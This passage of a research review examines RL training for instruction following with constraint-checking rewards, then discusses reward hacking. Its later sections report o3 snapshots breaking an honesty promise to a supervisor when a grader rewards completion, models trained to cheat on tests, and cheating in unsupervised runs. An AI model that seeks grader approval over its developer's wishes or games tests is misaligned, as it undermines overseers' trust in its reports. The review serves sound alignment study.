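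Transfer between single prompts and conversations was uneven. In the conversations, a model has to rewrite an earlier answer to meet a new constraint. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after three kinds of training.

| Training prompts | IFEval constraints, single prompt | IFBench constraints, single prompt | IFEval constraints, conversation | IFBench constraints, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
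| Single prompts | 89.1 | 45.9 | 85.2 | 71.7 |
| Conversations | 81.5 | 34.7 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
| Both | 86.6 | 54.8 | 89.5 | 72.9 |

Training on conversations alone raised the score on single IFBench prompts only from 31.3 to 34.7. In a conversation, the policy edits a finished answer, so it gets little practice at answering a request and meeting a constraint at the same time. Training on a mix of conversations and single prompts gave the best IFBench scores in both settings.

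### From short English prompts to other settings

VerIF tests transfer more broadly. Peng and colleagues trained models on about 22,000 English instructions, each a single prompt with an average of 6.2 constraints. They then tested the models on Multi-IF, which has conversations in several languages; SysBench, which tests whether a model follows a developer's standing instructions; and CFBench, which covers a wide range of constraint types.

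| Test | Tülu 3 after supervised training | With VerIF | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | With VerIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, every constraint met | 68.4 | 84.5 | 59.9 | 75.6 |
| Multi-IF, first turn | 67.3 | 79.4 | 55.8 | 66.0 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 40.3 | 54.0 | 32.7 | 41.9 |
| SysBench | 33.2 | 54.7 | 16.9 | 26.5 |
| FollowBench, share of constraints met | 62.0 | 68.6 | 53.9 | 61.0 |
| CFBench | 63.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 68.0 |

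Both models improved on every test. The Tülu model gained about as much on the third turn of a conversation as on the first, although it had never trained on conversations. This is probably because the models could already produce compliant responses, but not reliably. Before training, their chance of meeting every constraint in an IFEval prompt was over 20 percentage points higher with 64 attempts than with one. Reinforcement learning can make compliant responses more frequent without teaching a new skill for each language or setting.

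Other abilities mostly held up after VerIF training. The Tülu model's score on GSM8K, the school maths test, rose from 78.8 to 83.4, and its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0. The R1-Distill model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. IF-RLVR lowered another Tülu version's score on the same benchmark from 33.5 to 21.3, but that version started much higher, and the two Tülu models ended at similar levels. The gain under VerIF therefore doesn't show that VerIF would have preserved the stronger version's quality.

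Peng and colleagues also removed parts of the verifier, and the results show what transfers from one kind of constraint to the other. About 78 percent of the constraints in their data were soft.

| Which constraints the reward covered | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Hard only, checked by code | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Soft only, checked by a judge | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
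| Both, all checked by a judge | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Both, each with its own checker | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |

Rewarding only soft constraints improved performance on IFEval, which contains only hard ones. Rewarding only hard constraints lowered the CFBench score below its starting value. The prompts in that run still contained soft constraints, so the policy may have learned to ignore them. This result fits the simple calculation earlier, in which a strict reward protects only the listed requirements, although the reward here was not fully all-or-nothing.

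By contrast, Zeng and colleagues found that training on hard constraints worked better than training on soft ones for all four of their models. They sorted instructions into separate training sets, whereas Peng and colleagues left the unchecked constraints in the instructions. The judges and models also differed, so we can't tell from these two experiments which kind of constraint transfers better.

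A weaker judge lowered scores most outside IFEval. When Peng and colleagues replaced QwQ-32B with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that hadn't been trained as a judge, the Tülu model's SysBench score fell from 54.7 to 42.7, while its IFEval score fell by 7.4 points. Training the small judge on about 130,000 of QwQ's verdicts raised the SysBench score to 49.5. The small judge needed one graphics processor, compared with eight for QwQ.

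### Tests that also check the answer

Yoon and colleagues tested IF-RLVR on three harder benchmarks, whose criteria cover the request as well as the constraints. They used nine measures (two from AdvancedIF, three from FollowBench and four from ComplexBench) in five model settings, which gave 45 comparisons with the original models. IF-RLVR improved the score in 14 of them, and CALIF, which adds a bonus for responses that are about as expected as the original model's, improved it in 40.

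| Model | AdvancedIF, every criterion met: before / IF-RLVR / CALIF | Measures improved by IF-RLVR, of 9 | Measures improved by CALIF, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.1 / 12.4 / 19.3 | 0 | 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | 23.9 / 23.6 / 26.5 | 3 | 9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9 / 29.0 / 34.1 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 41.1 / 44.6 / 46.2 | 6 | 8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 27.7 / 28.4 / 32.9 | 2 | 8 |

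The 45 comparisons are not independent, because each benchmark derives several measures from the same responses, and some of the differences are tiny. The pattern of improvements is still informative. Four of IF-RLVR's 14 improvements were on ComplexBench's format score, the measure closest to the training constraints. Nine of the 14 came from the two settings with reasoning.

The same kind of training raised scores on new constraints that code can check and usually lowered them on tests with broader criteria. On FollowBench, IF-RLVR reduced the Tülu model's share of constraints met from 75.4 to 72.2 percent, whereas VerIF had raised it for an earlier Tülu version. Unlike IF-RLVR, VerIF used a judge to check soft constraints during training. The starting models also differ, but a natural reading is that a policy gets better at new requirements when they resemble something the reward covers.

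These losses aren't an inevitable cost of learning constraints, since CALIF reversed most of them using the same prompts and the same constraint checks.

### Reasoning practice and instruction following

Many developers also train models on maths problems, where the reward depends only on the final answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that such training can make models worse at following instructions, especially in long responses. This evidence concerns reasoning training and pass-or-fail rewards in general. A maths reward doesn't depend on format or length beyond what the checker needs, so it gives the model no incentive to keep following instructions about them.

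Peng and colleagues report that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger reasoning model, scored 35.0 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, scored 13.6. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the chat model did better, scoring 71.5 to the reasoning model's 59.9. But R1-Distill learned from examples, not rewards, so a pass-or-fail reward cannot explain this gap.

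Instruction following can also recover. VerIF raised that model's IFEval score to 75.6, while its Omni-MATH score fell only from 35.0 to 33.6. Reasoning doesn't necessarily interfere with following instructions, either. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, the untrained Qwen3-4B met every AdvancedIF criterion more often with reasoning than without it. Tu and colleagues recommend including an instruction or format component in the reward, as recipes that mix maths with constraint prompts already do, or at least testing instruction following separately.

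### Guessing when an admission earns nothing

When a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know." Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of getting a factual question right. Guessing earns 0.2 on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. In GRPO, "I don't know" also gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer whenever another rollout in the group is right. Over many questions, this should make the model admit ignorance less often.

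The Beam recipe changes the incentive by giving a reward of 0.5 for an admission. A policy that maximises its reward should then answer only when its chance of being right is above 50 percent. More generally, if the reward for an admission is a, guessing has a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds a.

Tu and colleagues compared chat models with reasoning models on factual questions. For each model, they report the number of questions it left unanswered, its accuracy on the questions that all models of the same size answered, and its calibration error, which is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

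| Model | Unanswered questions | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| With supervised reasoning training | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| With reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| With supervised reasoning training | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| With reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
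| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

In the two Qwen families, nearly all of the drop in unanswered questions had already appeared with supervised training. The reinforcement-learning versions behaved almost the same, so the table gives little evidence that pass-or-fail rewards caused the guessing there. However, the supervised examples came from a reasoning model and may have passed on its tendency to always answer.

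DeepSeek's R1 left far fewer questions unanswered than V3, but it was also better calibrated and more accurate on the shared questions. It was only modestly accurate on the questions it newly attempted. If, hypothetically, a fifth of the 399 extra answers were right, users would get about 80 more correct answers and 320 more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

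These tests used factual questions, but instructions with several constraints can create much the same incentive. Suppose a user asks for a summary of under 40 words that also quotes a 50-word passage in full. The most helpful reply would point out the conflict. An all-or-nothing reward gives that reply 0, the same as a failed attempt, unless the developer has specified that pointing out the conflict counts as success. Under partial credit, the reply may score lower than an attempt that breaks the word limit without saying so.

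### Does learned cheating spread?

When a model exploits a verifier, the behaviour may be limited to that task or part of a wider change. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied the wider change in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite this and related work as evidence that training on overt cheating increases misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. This evidence concerns exploitable rewards in general, not instructions with several constraints.

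One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model in the training prompt that exploiting the checks is acceptable. A model that exploits them is following its instructions, so the reward no longer trains it to act against what its developer asked for. According to Højmark and colleagues, this reduces the spread of bad behaviour but can still generalise in undesirable ways. It also doesn't make the checks more accurate.

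It is unclear whether rewarding bad replies to constraint prompts would also make a model dishonest or harmful in other settings, because no experiment here tests this. A model that answers a question about Python code with "config" has neglected the request, but it has not broken an explicit rule or tampered with a test.

### Following the grader

Højmark and colleagues distinguish doing the task from reward-seeking, which is doing whatever the model believes its grader rewards. Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that a model can cheat without being reward-seeking. A simulated boat that circles endlessly to collect points earns reward in an unintended way, but it has no concept of a grader. A model can also seek reward without cheating, for example by leaving a programming test alone only because it expects a grader to catch any tampering.

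The two dispositions look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues used three steps to give models new beliefs about the grader.

1. They wrote two sets of artificial documents. In one, the grader prefers one behaviour and the developer the opposite. The other set reverses the two preferences.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set.
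3. They gave both copies the same task and measured how far their behaviour differed.

A large difference in the direction the grader prefers means that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model might not believe them or might realise it is being tested.

They applied this to snapshots from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

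| Snapshot | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents as in the 87 percent condition. The documents therefore mainly changed its behaviour when they said the grader wanted honesty. The developer's wishes were the opposite of the grader's in both conditions and had much less influence. On 14 coding evaluations, snapshots also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Their preferences between two parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

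Deliberately training a model to cheat had a larger effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86. This links cheating to reward-seeking in that model, although Meinke's boat shows that the two don't always occur together.

All these results concern reinforcement learning in general, and the o3 run covered much more than instruction following. The closest evidence for a model known to have trained with an all-or-nothing constraint reward is negative. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method with versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. It was a course project by one independent researcher, and Olmo 3 presumably went through far less reinforcement learning than o3, but the result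 does show that the effect is not automatic.

### When training favours pleasing the grader

A behaviour can spread during training without appearing in any check. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a simple formula for this. Let f be the fraction of rollouts that show a behaviour, Ā their average advantage, and K a constant that depends on the training recipe. In each batch, the behaviour's weight in the policy, on a logarithmic scale, changes by

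Δθ = K × f × Ā

Suppose 10 percent of responses to an instruction earn the all-or-nothing reward. One fifth of the responses begin by restating the constraints, and 30 percent of those pass, compared with 5 percent of the rest. Subtracting the overall pass rate of 0.1 from 0.3 and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also 0.3, gives the restating responses an average advantage of about 0.67. The change in how often the model restates the constraints is proportional to this advantage multiplied by the share of responses that already do so, which is about 0.13. If only 1 percent of responses restated the constraints, with the same average advantage, the product would be about 0.007. A rare behaviour therefore spreads slowly at first, even if it works well.

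The Beam team found that this combination of frequency and advantage predicted the changes better than the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning alone. They also used it to predict how a revised reward would suppress unwanted behaviour. Before starting the full run, a developer could therefore look for worrying behaviours that correlate with success.

The restating need not cause the success. Careful responses may tend both to restate the constraints and to meet them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates how such a correlation can affect training, using a small artificial policy trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on a hidden quality, but actions could also have a trait that correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no available action had the trait, its frequency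 did not change.

Switching from partial credit to an all-or-nothing reward changes which responses count as successes, so it can also change which other traits successful responses tend to have. For example, extreme brevity might correlate more strongly with meeting every word-level constraint than with meeting most of them. No experiment here has measured this.

Pleasing the grader has an advantage over narrower habits because it can work in many different tasks. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 training batches equally among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works in only one kind gets reinforced in at most 1,000 batches, or at most 100 if the same 10,000 are divided among 100 kinds. A habit of working out what the grader wants can earn reward in all 10,000 batches in both cases, so it may overtake the tricks even if it starts out much rarer.

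*Physics of RL* analyses a mathematical toy model and hypothesises that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, more diversity can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to help researchers quantitatively compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Both works concern reinforcement learning in general.

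In the experiments on constraints, more varied training improved transfer. This is in some tension with the hypothesis about diversity but compatible with it, because following instructions, like satisfying the grader, is a strategy that works across tasks. When the grader checks exactly the requirements in the prompt, both strategies lead to the same response and earn the same reward. They differ when the user wants something the grader doesn't check, and training cannot favour following instructions there unless someone adds a check.

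### Graded tasks and ordinary use

A model may behave differently in ordinary use than it does in training. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of prompts, not a fixed trait. A model might try to satisfy the user in casual chat but reason about graders in a long programming task that resembles its training.

Some users of recent models make a stronger case against a general drive for reward. They see little cheating when they work closely with a model on everyday tasks, and they suspect that training has mostly taught it separate reflexes. These are habits that earned reward in training and now appear in similar situations whether or not they serve a purpose. Other users report cheating in ordinary programming work, often during long unsupervised runs. Those runs differ from everyday use in both difficulty and oversight, so the reports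 don't show that resemblance to graded tasks causes the cheating.

The method of Højmark and colleagues can help distinguish the two accounts. Reward-seeking behaviour should change when the model comes to believe that the grader dislikes that behaviour, whereas a pure reflex should persist. The late o3 snapshot changed its behaviour sharply, so reflexes alone cannot explain its broken promises. The Olmo 3 result fits the reflex account at least as well as the reward-seeking one. For a model trained on all-or-nothing constraint rewards, the test could use documents claiming that the grader either does or does not check the quality of the answer. It could then compare the model's answers to both ordinary requests and prompts that look like benchmark items. If the answers got worse only when the model believed that nobody checked their quality, the model would have learned to satisfy the checker,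 and a high score on either kind of prompt would be weak evidence of how it treats users.
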